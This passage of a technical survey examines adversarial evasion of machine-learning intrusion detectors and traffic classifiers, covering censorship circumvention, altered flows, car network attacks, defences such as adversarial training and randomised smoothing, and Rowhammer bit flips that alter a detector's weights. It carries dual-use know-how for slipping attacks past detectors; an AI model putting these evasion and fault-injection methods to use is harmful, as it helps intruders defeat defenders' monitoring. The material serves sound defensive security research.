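The experiments replayed recorded attacks and involved no real victim. For floods, Liu and colleagues checked that the bandwidth distribution hardly changed. For the other attacks, they argue that the traffic keeps its effect because the payloads stay the same. This is reasonable for a port scan or a malicious web request if the victim ignores the decoys. A traffic normaliser could remove those decoys before the detector counted them.

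### Disguising traffic from a censor

States that censor the internet can use similar classifiers to decide whether to block an encrypted connection based on its first few packets. Circumvention software changes the size and timing of packets to evade these classifiers. This is also an integrity attack and works the same way as an intruder's, but many people consider its purpose legitimate because it gives people access to information that a state withholds.

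*NetGuise* assumes a user who controls one end of a tunnel and has a cooperating relay at the other end, beyond the censor. Each end can pad and delay the packets it sends. Malware that contacts its operator's server also has a cooperating machine at the other end, but an intruder attacking an unwilling machine does not. NetGuise is otherwise more restricted than NetMasquerade, because it can't insert packets. Padding may add at most 30% to the data in the first 30 packets, and delays may add at most 50% to their duration.

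The goal is also more demanding, because a flow has to pass as one particular permitted application, such as video streaming. The table shows this targeted success rate alongside the untargeted rate, which counts any flow the classifier no longer assigns to its true application. NetGuise learned from a surrogate and sent no queries to the censor's classifier.

| Recorded traffic | Targeted, all 30 packets visible | Targeted, packet by packet | Untargeted, all 30 packets visible | Untargeted, packet by packet |
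|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN tunnels (VANT) | 82.0% | 33.2% | 90.1% | 56.3% |
| Mobile applications (UTMobileNet) | 81.8% | 5.6% | 89.7% | 41.9% |
| Video streaming (VideoPF) | 85.7% | Not reported | 92.8% | Not reported |

A live tunnel couldn't achieve the rates for 30 visible packets this way, because NetGuise would have to hold back the first packet until the other 29 had arrived, and some of those are sent only in reply to earlier packets. The paper therefore treats these rates as an upper bound. In the packet-by-packet test, NetGuise has access only to packets that have already arrived and can't revise a packet after sending it.

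On mobile traffic, the resulting 5.6% is not far above the 3.2% that random padding and delay achieved in the main tests. On VPN traffic, NetGuise used almost all of its delay allowance but added only 3% more data, perhaps because it could not predict early on where padding would help. NetGuise still outperformed two other attacks adapted to the same rules. One of them, Amoeba, could query the classifier after every packet and averaged 13.9%.

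The untargeted rates may be more relevant to intrusion, because if a detector distinguishes only between malicious and normal traffic, an intruder only needs to change the label. But these classifiers distinguish between applications, so the rates don't measure how often malicious traffic would be classified as normal.

Some disguises are easier than others because padding can only make packets larger. The VPN recordings include command-and-control traffic, a class that covers tunnels, proxies and covert channels. Streaming packets were on average 467 bytes larger than command-and-control packets, and NetGuise successfully disguised command-and-control traffic as streaming 85.8% of the time when it had access to all 30 packets. Chat packets were about the same size but further apart in time, so NetGuise had to rely mainly on adding delay, and it succeeded 80.2% of the time.

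The source of the training traffic also matters. When NetGuise disguised mobile traffic without retraining, its targeted success was 48.5% after training on video traffic and 42.1% after training on VPN traffic, again with all 30 packets visible.

*NetGuise* counts any altered flow that breaks the rules as a failure. The paper also reports a test in which 200 altered flows crossed a simulated network that ran real protocol software. After the crossing, 80.1% still passed as the chosen application, compared with 3.2% of unaltered flows. Disguises that relied on timing lost about three percentage points because small network delays disturbed them. The replay tool sends recorded packets on schedule whether or not it receives replies, so the test covered the traffic's format and timing. It did not show that an application would run properly through the tunnel.

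A censor can also use other evidence, such as the relay's address. NetGuise does not change the message that opens an encrypted connection, and that message often identifies the software that sent it. A censor could find a connection suspicious if its packet sizes match a video application but its opening message matches a different program.

### Altered flows that look natural

*NetDiffuser* (Kumar, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) works with features instead of packets, but it addresses a problem that the other attacks mostly ignore. Gradient attacks tend to produce unusual combinations of features, which a second model in front of the detector can filter out. NetDiffuser tries to create altered flows that such a filter accepts. The attack assumes full knowledge of the detector.

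NetDiffuser uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from data. It adds noise to the features of a real flow and then removes it in steps. After each step, a gradient method changes some of the features to make the detector more likely to reach a wrong decision, and the next step moves the flow back towards feature combinations common in real traffic.

The gradient method changes only features that correlate weakly with the others, which are 30 of the 77 in the CIC-IDS2017 recordings. Weakly correlated features can still constrain each other. For example, the shortest packet in a flow can't be longer than the average packet, however weakly the two lengths correlate across the dataset. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that some dependence remains, and they did not build packets to match the altered features.

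Kumar and colleagues report a success rate up to 29.93% higher than that of existing attacks. This figure matches the difference in percentage points between NetDiffuser (35.51%) and the fast gradient sign method (5.58%) on recordings of floods sent from many machines. They define success as the relative loss of accuracy that remains after the filter has removed the flows it flags as altered, so 35.51% is not the share of malicious flows that got through.

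In that test, the detector's accuracy was 99.82% on unaltered flows and 97.39% on NetDiffuser's flows without the filter. With the filter, it fell to 64.37%, so the operator would have done better to switch the filter off.

In other tests, the altered flows did fool the detector itself. On CIC-IDS2017, they reduced the accuracy of a network with one hidden layer from 95.30% to 70.10%, and the filter made almost no difference. Without the filter, the fast gradient sign method did far more damage, reducing accuracy to 5.59%. The filter restored accuracy to 70.96%, which left the method about as effective as the natural-looking flows.

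### False messages inside a car

A car's electronic units exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, which has no built-in way to verify a message's sender. In *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who already controls one unit and wants to send false values, such as a wrong engine speed. They tested six neural detectors. Two were autoencoders, and the other four predicted the next message and raised an alarm if the real one differed too much.

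The experiments measured success by how far the detection rate fell. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector lowered the rate by 31 percentage points on average, using the strongest method. An attacker who had only the detector's training data lowered it by 10 points, as did one who had neither the data nor the model. Both of these attackers worked through a surrogate model, and some of their alterations made the attack easier to detect.

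The largest fall in detection rate was 86 points, from 100% to 14%, for false gear messages. The alterations came from a very simple surrogate trained on the target's own data, and they failed completely when the surrogate was trained on other data. For false engine-speed messages, alterations from the same kind of surrogate lowered the detection rate of five of the six detectors by about 85 points, without any knowledge of the detector.

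Both results come from a dataset in which the signals hardly vary. The average alteration in these tests rounded to zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so the unaltered messages were probably only just above the alarm threshold. Longari and colleagues also used recordings of more than two hours of driving, to which they added artificial attacks. The largest fall on those recordings was about 60 points, and it required full knowledge of the detector.

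Altering the attack messages to evade detection sometimes undid the attack. In one scenario, the attacker silences a unit, sends messages in its place and gradually moves one signal to a false value. The alterations often moved that signal back to roughly what the silenced unit would have sent. The messages escaped detection, but Longari and colleagues note that the result was almost the same as not attacking. These cases still count as evasion in the detection rate.

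Messages also follow each other too quickly for an attacker to calculate each alteration in real time. Longari and colleagues therefore tested whether attackers could prepare whole sequences in advance and send them when the traffic was suitable. This worked reliably for two of the twelve message types, both of which had signals that changed slowly. For the other ten, the preceding traffic had to match the original recording almost exactly, which rarely happened.

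### One attack, six success rates

Ranking these attacks by their headline figures would be misleading because the figures measure different things. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 malicious flows and 1,000 normal ones. It catches 900 of the malicious flows and raises 50 false alarms. An attacker then alters the 900 detected flows, and the detector classifies 720 of them as normal. Of those 720, only 540 meet the limits on real packets, and 270 still carry out the attack.

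| Measure of success | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all malicious flows that the detector misses, as in Liu and colleagues | (100 + 720) / 1,000 | 82% |
| Share of caught flows whose label changes, as in Zolbayar and colleagues | 720 / 900 | 80% |
| Fall in the detection rate, as in Longari and colleagues | 90% − 18% | 72 points |
| Same share, with invalid flows counted as failures, as in *NetGuise* | 540 / 900 | 60% |
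| Relative fall in accuracy, as in Kumar and colleagues but without a filter | (92.5% − 56.5%) / 92.5% | 39% |
| Share that evades detection and still works, the standard of Zou and colleagues | 270 / 900 | 30% |

The 82% includes 100 flows that the detector would have missed anyway. Counting such flows inflates the figure slightly for a good detector and greatly for a poor one, such as the detector of Sheatsley and colleagues. Measuring the fall in the detection rate instead can make an attack on a poor detector look less effective than it is. In the car study, for example, no detector caught more than 36% of the unaltered messages in attacks that replay old messages in place of new ones. The detection rate for these attacks therefore could not fall by more than 36 points, even if every altered message escaped.

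A high evasion rate per flow can also overstate an intruder's chances. If an intrusion takes ten flows, each with a 96.65% chance of passing, the chance that all ten pass is about 71%, assuming outcomes are independent. At 74.75%, NetMasquerade's lowest rate, the chance of all ten passing is about 5%.

Replaying recorded traffic adds further uncertainty, because the victim's replies arrive at their original times even if the attacker delays the packets that prompted them. On a live network the replies would arrive later too, which would change any feature calculated from traffic in both directions. Zou and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on live networks, but they covered only two kinds of attack.

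### Flaws in the recorded traffic

The recordings can distort the results. Sheatsley and colleagues and Zolbayar and colleagues both attacked detectors trained on NSL-KDD, a dataset derived from traffic that researchers simulated in 1998 for a US military evaluation of intrusion detectors. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee, Bagheri and colleagues (2009) found that about three-quarters of the records in an earlier version were duplicates. They removed the duplicates to create NSL-KDD, but warned that it still might not represent real networks well.

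CIC-IDS2017 is newer, but *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) found errors in how its creators generated the traffic, grouped packets into flows, computed features and assigned labels. The corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original flows. Such errors can raise or lower a measured success rate. If some flows labelled as attacks are harmless, getting them past the detector does not help an attacker. If the labels depend on a mistake in the feature software, the detector may learn that mistake, and an attacker can then evade it by changing something unrelated to the attack.

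Zolbayar and colleagues' results differed widely between NSL-KDD and CIC-IDS2017, which suggests that the choice of dataset can matter more than the choice of attack. Longari and colleagues similarly found that alterations that worked on one set of car recordings often failed on the other. In one set, the recordings with attacks did not match those without, so the researchers trained their detectors on the untampered parts of the attack recordings.

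The botnet recordings that Liu and colleagues used contained almost no normal traffic, so they added normal flows recorded elsewhere, on the backbone link. A detector trained on this mixture may partly learn to tell the two networks apart instead of telling malicious traffic from normal traffic. Traffic-BERT had also learned normal traffic patterns from recordings made on the same link two months earlier. Liu and colleagues say the two sets of recordings are uncorrelated, but the attacker was still imitating traffic from the link that supplied the detector's normal examples. This overlap affects 24 of the 72 combinations. The average success rate was about 97% in those and 96% in the other 48, so the overlap can't explain the overall result.

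## Defending a detector against altered traffic

A detector can learn to catch altered traffic if its training data include some. Alatawi's ensemble, trained on adversarial examples, let through only 3% of altered malicious samples. But the attacker built those samples against a different model, and a defence also has to work when the attacker targets the defended detector itself.

### Training on the worst case

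Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training flow, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the correct label. The inner maximisation is an attack in which a method such as projected gradient descent looks for the allowed change to each flow that raises the loss the most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the altered flows. Adjusting the weights can create new weaknesses, so the attack has to run again at every step, which slows training.

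Suppose the operator of the invented detector allows for changes of up to 0.3 in each feature. The worst such change lowers the malicious flow's weighted sum by 0.9, from 2.3 to 1.4, and the detector still flags the flow. For the average flow, the worst change raises the sum from −0.5 to 0.4, causing a false alarm. No set of weights classifies every altered flow correctly, and the compromise usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered traffic.

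An operator worried only about evasion could alter just the malicious training examples, but this pushes the boundary towards normal traffic. If training raised the bias from −0.5 to −0.1, an attacker who delays and pads packets would have to move each feature by 1.5 instead of 1.28, and the attack would take 200 seconds instead of 174. But the average flow's sum would be only 0.1 below the threshold, so many more normal flows would raise alarms. Since attacks are rare, the extra false alarms would outweigh the benefit of making evasion harder.

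### Real packets as training examples

When Jin and Apostolaki replaced each training flow with a version altered by projected gradient descent, their classifiers became harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary traffic. They blame much of the loss on training on altered flows that no attacker could send, or that no longer belong to their original class.

PANTS, which turns feature changes into valid packet sequences, supplies more realistic examples. Jin and Apostolaki used it to attack a classifier, trained the classifier on the flows that evaded it, and repeated the process. They report that robustness improved by 52.7%, including against attackers with different abilities from those used in training, without any loss of accuracy. The gain didn't come simply from having more data, since synthetic traffic made to resemble the original recordings was 92–99% less effective for three types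 of model and did nothing for a fourth. Flows from Amoeba, the attack that learns by trial and error, also helped less, possibly because it keeps exploiting one weakness instead of finding others.

The invented detector shows why the choice of training examples matters. Suppose training on real packets halves the weights on packet rate and packet size, both of which the sender controls, doubles the weight on the server's share of bytes, and leaves the bias at −0.5.

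| | Original detector | Reweighted detector |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (rate, size, server's share) | 1.2, −0.8, −1.0 | 0.6, −0.4, −2.0 |
| Weighted sum of the malicious flow | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Change needed if every feature moves freely | 0.77 in each | 0.60 in each |
| Straight-line distance to the boundary | 1.31 | 0.85 |
| Change needed with real delay and padding | 1.28 in rate and size | 3.0 in rate |
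| Packet rate after that change | 69 per second | 0 |

Padding no longer helps the attacker, because it lowers the server's share, which cancels the gain from larger packets. An attacker using delay alone would have to reduce the packet rate to zero. The reweighted detector therefore stops this attack, although it looks weaker than the original on both feature-space measures. Training on arbitrary feature vectors would push the detector away from these weights, because an attacker who could set features freely could exploit the large weight on the server's share.

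A real attacker could exploit it too if they can make the server send a large file over the same connection. Training on real packets protects only against the edits the defender thought to include. The PANTS experiments also didn't include an intrusion detector, so they don't show whether a detector trained this way could keep its false positive rate as low as one in a thousand.

### When the attacker retrains too

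An attacker can respond to a retrained detector by searching again for alterations that evade it. *NetGuise* reports four rounds of this process on VPN traffic. In each round, the attacker trained a new traffic-shaping model. The censor then added the resulting flows, correctly labeled, to its original training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

The share of flows that passed as the chosen application fell from 82.4% to 62.8% after the first round of retraining, then to 52.4%, 46.8% and 43.5%. The best competing attack ended at 17.8%. Each round helped less than the one before. The flows that still passed were probably closer to real examples of the permitted application, so a classifier that rejected them would risk blocking legitimate traffic.

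These rates come from the setting in which the attacker can see all 30 packets before altering the first, which favours the attacker. The censor also had an advantage, because it learned from altered versions of the same recordings that the experiment used for testing and so had already seen close variants of the next round's flows.

The censor also received every altered flow with the right label. An operator lacks these labels, because the flows most useful for retraining are the ones the detector passed as normal. The operator can generate substitutes with a tool like PANTS, or recover real ones by investigating an intrusion discovered by other means.

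### A guarantee for small changes

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against attacks that it didn't include. Randomised smoothing does offer one, within limits. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, have the model classify many noisy copies of an input and return the most common answer. If the noise in every feature is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no change shorter than R can alter that answer:

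R = (σ / 2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability of the most common class and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. R is a straight-line (L2) distance.

Suppose σ is 0.5, and the detector flags 90% of a flow's noisy copies and passes 10%. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. Altering the flow shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but after a short shift the new cloud still mostly overlaps the old one. Even in the worst case, a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, the flow has to move 0.64 before the share of flagged copies drops from 90% to 50%.

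The defender can only estimate these probabilities from a sample, so has to allow for sampling error. If all of 200 noisy copies get the same label, the true probability could still be as low as 96.6%, at 99.9% confidence. With σ at 0.25, that limits the radius to 0.46. With 10,000 copies the limit is 0.80, but the detector has to classify 50 times as many copies.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes certificates based on 200 copies for detectors built on language models. The smoothed detectors resisted attacks developed against a surrogate model more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points on one dataset. Part of the gap arises because the attack tests include only flows that the detector classified correctly beforehand, while certified accuracy counts wrong answers and abstentions as failures. The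 attacks were also fixed in advance, so an attacker who targeted the smoothed detector directly might do better.

### Smoothing built for traffic

Ordinary smoothing adds the same amount of noise to every feature, which suits pixels better than a mixture of durations, byte counts and flags. *BARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that learns how much noise each feature can take and adjusts the noise to the classification boundary, so the certified region can extend further in some features than in others. Wang and colleagues tested it on Kitsune, on CADE, which looks for new kinds of traffic, and on ACID, which sorts traffic into known classes.

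| Detector and attack | Mean radius, ordinary smoothing | Mean radius, BARS |
|---|---|---|
| CADE, SSH password guessing | 0.004 | 0.018 |
| CADE, web server flood | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| CADE, infiltration | 0.094 | 0.231 |
| ACID, FTP password guessing | 0.111 | 0.151 |
| ACID, distributed flood | 0.141 | 0.186 |
| ACID, botnet | 0.342 | 0.511 |

The radius for each flow is the maximum distance each feature can move within the certified region, averaged over the flow's features. BARS gave larger regions in every case, although some remained tiny.

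Wang and colleagues certified normal packets for Kitsune instead of malicious ones. Their certificates guarantee that a small change to normal traffic won't set off an alarm. This helps against false positives, but evasion attacks start from malicious traffic, which the certificates don't cover.

Certification is also slow. Certifying what appears to be a sample of 1,000 Kitsune packets took about 20 seconds on a machine with a high-end graphics card, or 20 milliseconds per packet. The busiest camera mentioned in Kitsune's own tests sent a packet roughly every 5 milliseconds, so certification at that speed would fall behind. An operator could instead certify a sample of the traffic, or use smoothing offline to compare detectors.

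Wang and colleagues also used the learned noise as training data for ACID. This cut the success rate of projected gradient descent on FTP password guessing from 100% to 40%. The success rate of BAP, a generator-based attack, fell only to 85%. Both attacks altered feature vectors by at most 0.2 per feature, so an attacker able to make larger changes might succeed more often.

### A valid certificate that doesn't protect

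The constrained attack on the invented detector lowers the packet rate by 1.28, raises the packet size by 1.28 and, as a side effect, lowers the server's share by 0.26. The straight-line length of that change is about 1.8, nearly three times the radius of 0.64 in the example above.

A better certificate wouldn't stop the attack. With noise of 0.5, the invented detector flags about 99.6% of the malicious flow's noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 1.31. This is exactly the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, so no method could certify a larger radius. The attack still gets through, because the attacker needs only some padding and an extra 74 seconds.

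The certificate correctly guarantees that no change shorter than 1.31 evades the detector. But it covers changes in features, while the attacker works with packets, and an easy edit to the packets can change a feature a lot. Suppose the shortest gap between packets in a flow is 0.5 seconds, and this feature has a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds. Sending one decoy packet a millisecond after another packet changes the feature by about 2.5 standard deviations. Much of the certified region may also consist of feature combinations that no traffic can produce.

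Liu and colleagues tested this weakness by running NetMasquerade, their attack that learns from dropped traffic, against two detectors defended with BARS. The attack kept a high success rate on all eight sets of attack traffic. They explain that its inserted and delayed packets carry the flow outside the region that BARS certifies. On some sets, the attack did better than against the undefended detector, probably because the noise added by BARS made the detector less accurate.

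A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, whether or not it is correct. If the attacker lowers the malicious flow's weighted sum to −0.5, the invented detector would certify the altered flow as normal within a radius of 0.28, the same radius as for the average flow.

In *CertTA* (2025), Yan, Liu and colleagues based the guarantee more closely on the changes attackers make to traffic. Their method adds noise that imitates padding, delays and inserted packets, and certifies against combinations of all three. They report much stronger guarantees than earlier methods across six traffic models and two datasets. Because the limit can be expressed in delay or extra packets, an operator can compare it with how much of either an attack could tolerate and still work. The certificate does not cover an attacker who can exceed the limit without spoiling the attack, so floods that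 depend on speed should be easier to cover than a slow scan.

### Looking for signs of alteration

A defender can also leave the detector unchanged and add a second model that looks for tampering. MANDA, which Wang, Chen and colleagues presented in 2021, relies on two signs. First, an altered flow often stays near other flows of its original class, so a flow is suspicious if the detector classifies it as normal but its closest neighbours are malicious. Second, most attacks keep the change small, so altered flows tend to lie just past the detector's decision boundary, and adding a little noise often changes their classification.

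In the invented detector, the flow with all three features moved by 0.8 has a weighted sum of −0.1. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each feature would flip its verdict about 28% of the time. The same noise would flip the verdict on the average flow, which has a weighted sum of −0.5, about 0.2% of the time, and this difference is easy to detect.

MANDA caught up to 98.4% of altered samples on NSL-KDD with a false positive rate of 5%. On a network with 9,900 normal flows a day, that rate would add about 490 alarms, more than three times the 145 the detector raises on an ordinary day. The 98.4% also comes from general-purpose attacks that were not designed to avoid MANDA. An attacker who knew about the second sign could push the malicious flow to −0.5, where it reacts to noise no more than the average flow does. With real packets, this takes 208 seconds instead of 174.

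BARS can serve the same purpose, since a flow close to the boundary has a small certified radius. Wang and colleagues set an alarm for small radii in ACID. It caught every altered botnet flow in their test, and about 95% of its alarms were correct. Pushing the flow further past the boundary would increase its radius too, so this alarm has the same weakness.

*Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, July 2026) presents two detectors that look for more specific traces. Both defend against PANDA, an attack that writes the header fields and arrival times of 235 packets as a black-and-white image and alters only the bits that encode time. The first detector measures how much of the autoencoder's reconstruction error lies in the timing columns. On traffic from internet-connected cameras, this share averaged about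 4% for unaltered images and 32% for altered ones, and the detector flags any image with a share of 16% or more. The second detector is a small autoencoder trained only on timing bits.

The first detector caught 99.7% of altered images and wrongly flagged 2 of 39,058 unaltered ones. The second caught 98.6%, slightly below the figure in the paper's abstract, which is 0.99 or more for every measure on both detectors. On one device, a light bulb, the first detector caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans.

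The altered images were not a realistic test. PANDA moved each timing bit by 0.5, so a bit that started at 0 or 1 could end up at 0.5, which no packet can carry. When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the images as packets, they had to round times to whole microseconds and keep them in order. This removed most of the alteration's effect, and the main detector's error returned almost to its level for the unaltered attack. The first new detector was tested on images that no sender could transmit, and the second on packets that the main detector would probably have caught anyway.

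### An attacker who knows about the defence

Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about their detectors and left adaptive attacks to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker could alter other header fields and keep the timing close to normal.

An adaptive attacker treats the detector and its tampering check as one model. Both scores must fall below their thresholds, so the attacker searches for changes that minimise either a weighted sum of the scores or whichever score is further above its threshold. If both models have usable gradients, the method is the same as against a single model. The tampering check helps only if few changes to the traffic get past both models and still leave a working attack.

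Checks for adversarial examples have a poor record on images. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten published detection methods they examined, often by adding the check to the quantity their attack minimised. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen more defences. Most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but those attacks were too weak or missed the part of the defence that mattered.

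Attackers can't alter network traffic as freely as pixels, so defences might hold up better for intrusion detectors than for image classifiers. NetDiffuser gives reason to doubt this, since its natural-looking flows got past a filter that had caught most of the cruder ones. A high score against attackers who don't know about the defence is still informative, because many real attackers use ready-made tools, but it doesn't show how the defence would hold up once attackers learned about it.

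### Features that the sender can't set

The reweighted detector resisted evasion because it relied on the server's replies. In a more drastic version of this idea in *NetGuise*, the censor retrains its classifier without the features that padding and delay can change.

| Information the classifier uses | Accuracy on unaltered traffic (macro F1) | Flows passing as the chosen application |
|---|---|---|
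| First 30 packets: size, timing, direction | 97.2% | 82.4% |
| First 30 packets: timing, direction | 62.1% | 42.3% |
| First 30 packets: direction only | 41.5% | 2.7% |
| First 50 packets: size, timing, direction | 98.8% | 43.6% |
| First 100 packets: size, timing, direction | 97.7% | 26.1% |

Macro F1 is the F1 score averaged over the types of traffic. NetGuise can't change a packet's direction or insert packets, so the direction-only classifier gives an altered flow the same label as the original. The remaining 2.7% are therefore the classifier's ordinary mistakes. NetMasquerade can insert packets, which changes the sequence of directions, so this classifier might not resist it. In any case, an F1 score of 41.5% is too low to be of much use.

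Observing more packets worked far better in tests, reducing evasion without hurting accuracy, but NetGuise still altered only the first 30 packets and left the other 20 or 70 untouched. An attacker who knew that the classifier used 100 packets would alter all of them, adding more data and delay. An in-line intrusion detector that waits for more packets also has to let traffic through before classifying it, and a short attack could be over by the hundredth packet.

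Monitoring each sender for longer is a more promising defense against slow attacks. The constrained attack lowers its packet rate from 120 to 69 per second but still sends 12,000 packets, so a count of packets from one source over ten minutes would hardly change. To lower the count, the attacker would have to slow down much more or spread the attack over many addresses. However, storing these counts takes more memory, and harmless senders, such as a machine running a nightly backup, can also send traffic over long periods.

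A detector could also exclude many decoy packets from its features, such as NetMasquerade's packets with wrong sequence numbers, if it tracked each connection as the target does or sat behind a traffic normaliser. Neither measure would remove the delays an attacker adds.

### Hiding the verdict

NetMasquerade learns from whether its probes get a reply, so an operator could try to make those replies less informative. The detector could wait before blocking the source of a suspicious flow, or redirect the flow to a decoy server that answers as the real one would. Random false answers work less well, because NetMasquerade can still learn when some of its feedback is wrong. The operator would also have to drop some legitimate traffic to produce them. Liu and colleagues add that side channels, such as probes set to expire at a chosen point along the route, may reveal whether traffic got past the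 detector.

Their suggestions include changing the model's structure or weights at random while it runs, so that the attacker has no fixed boundary to learn. They also suggest training on altered packets and certifying limits on the number of inserted packets, but they tested none of these ideas. Hiding the detector's verdict from the attacker does nothing against transfer attacks, which don't use it.

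### Why capacity and rate limits do little

Spare processing capacity does not prevent evasion, because a faster processor would still calculate the wrong score. The altered flow may even take less work to process than the original if its packets arrive more slowly, as in the invented example.

Limits on traffic per sender do little to stop NetMasquerade from learning. The attack sometimes needs only 1,000 probes, which a botnet with 100 addresses could send in ten hours at one probe per address per hour. No limit that ordinary users could tolerate would block probing that slow. Once the attack has finished learning, it sends no more probes.

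Limits help when the disguised attack is a flood, because they cap the damage even if the detector misses it. Counting blocked flows across all senders may also expose an attacker who is still learning what the detector lets through, if an operator recognises the failed probes as variations on one pattern.

### Evidence from the protected machines

Adding a second neural detector that reads the same features gives less protection than it seems to, because examples that fool one model often fool another. Evidence from a different source is harder to hide with the same alteration. Delaying and padding packets can hide password guessing from a flow detector, but the server still records every failed login. Software on the server can also monitor decrypted content, new processes and changed files. Scarfone and Mell recommended in 2007 that organisations consider combining several types of detection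 system, including ones that run on individual machines.

Suppose an altered intrusion has a 96.65% chance of passing the network detector, which is NetMasquerade's average, and monitoring on the server catches 60% of intrusions regardless of how their packets look. The chance that both miss it is then 0.9665 × 0.4, or about 39%. If the detector missed every intrusion that the server monitoring missed, the chance would be 40%, so nearly all of the protection in this example comes from the server monitoring.

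Combining systems also brings back the problem of false alarms, because an operator who investigates every alarm from either system has to deal with the false alarms of both. Waiting until both systems agree would reduce them, but an attacker would then have to evade only one. A reasonable compromise is to act at once on strong evidence from either system and use the other to rank the weaker alarms. An intruder who gains full control of the server may be able to stop its monitoring or delete its records. Sending the records to another machine as they are written preserves those made up to that point, including the failed logins.

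## Changing the model on the device instead of the input

An attacker who can alter the detector's weights doesn't have to disguise any traffic. Defences against altered packets don't help, because the attack packets are unaltered and the detector computes their features correctly. The detector also keeps capturing traffic, calculating scores and writing logs, because a wrong weight is still a valid number.

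### How a stored or computed value changes

A computer's main memory stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second to restore it. Reading a row slightly disturbs the rows next to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads chosen rows so many thousands of times between two refreshes that a cell in a neighbouring row leaks enough charge to change its value. The program never writes to that cell, so the usual rules about which program may write where don't stop the attack. Newer memory detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but attackers can overload this mechanism by also reading many decoy rows.

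Faults can also affect calculations. A processor needs a minimum voltage to finish each step in time, and if the supply drops briefly, a circuit may pass on a result before it is correct. A laser pulse aimed at a chip can switch a transistor or change a memory cell.

| Cause | What changes | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Rowhammer | Stored bits, until something rewrites them | An ordinary program on the same machine or graphics card |
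| Voltage drop | Usually the result of one calculation | Control of the power supply or voltage settings, or a circuit on a chip shared with the victim |
| Laser pulse | A stored bit or the result of one calculation | The chip itself, usually opened, and laboratory equipment |

Most published attacks on neural networks use Rowhammer, which needs no physical access. Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, note that other ways of flipping a bit would also work for their attack, and cite work on voltage attacks against shared programmable chips and laser faults in a microcontroller's memory.

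A Rowhammer attacker can flip only some bits, because not every memory cell is weak enough and a given cell usually flips in just one direction. The search in *DeepHammer* (2020) therefore considers only weight bits for which the machine has a cell that flips at the right position and in the right direction. The attacker usually also needs a copy of the weights to know which bits are worth flipping.

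An outsider has nowhere to run such a program if the detector is on a dedicated device, but a detector that shares a cloud machine or graphics card with other customers is more exposed.

### One bit in the invented detector

To save memory and time, many deployed models store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a common scale. With a scale of 0.0125, the invented detector stores its weights of 1.2, −0.8 and −1.0 as 96, −64 and −80. In the usual signed format, the top bit counts for −128 and the other seven for 64, 32, 16 and so on down to 1. The packet-rate weight, 96, is 01100000. Flipping its top bit gives 11100000, which is −128 + 64 + 32 = −32, so the weight changes from 1.2 to −0.4.

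| Flow (packet rate, packet size, server's share) | Score before | Score after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious (1.5, −0.5, −0.6) | 0.91 | 0.475 | Now passes |
| Normal (−0.5, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.17 | Still passes |
| Average (0, 0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.38 | None |
| Normal, slow with small packets (−1.0, −0.5, 0) | 0.21 | 0.57 | False alarm |

The attacker can now send all 12,000 packets at full speed, in 100 seconds instead of the 174 that delay and padding required. The flip also affects other traffic, because it lowers each flow's weighted sum by 1.6 times the packet rate, making fast flows less likely to be flagged and slow ones more likely. A quiet remote login session that sends a few small packets might start to raise alarms, which could reveal the flip. How soon anyone noticed would depend on how much of this traffic the network carries.

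Of the 24 bits in the three weights, the top bit of the packet-rate weight is the only one that lets this malicious flow through when flipped. Flipping the next bit down lowers the weight to 0.4 and gives the flow a score of 0.75, which the detector still flags. Flipping the lowest bit changes the weight only to 1.2125.

Floating-point weights are more fragile because some of their bits set the order of magnitude. If the detector stored its weights in the common 16-bit format, flipping one of these bits would multiply the packet-size weight of −0.8 by 65,536, to about −52,000. The detector would then flag almost every flow with smaller-than-average packets and pass almost every flow with larger ones, whatever their other features.

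### Flips that ruin a model

*One bit Flip is All You Need* (2023) sorts bit-flip attacks by whether they aim to reduce a model's accuracy to chance, plant a backdoor or change the answer for one chosen input. *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) pursued the first goal against image classifiers with 8-bit weights. Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in one network cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

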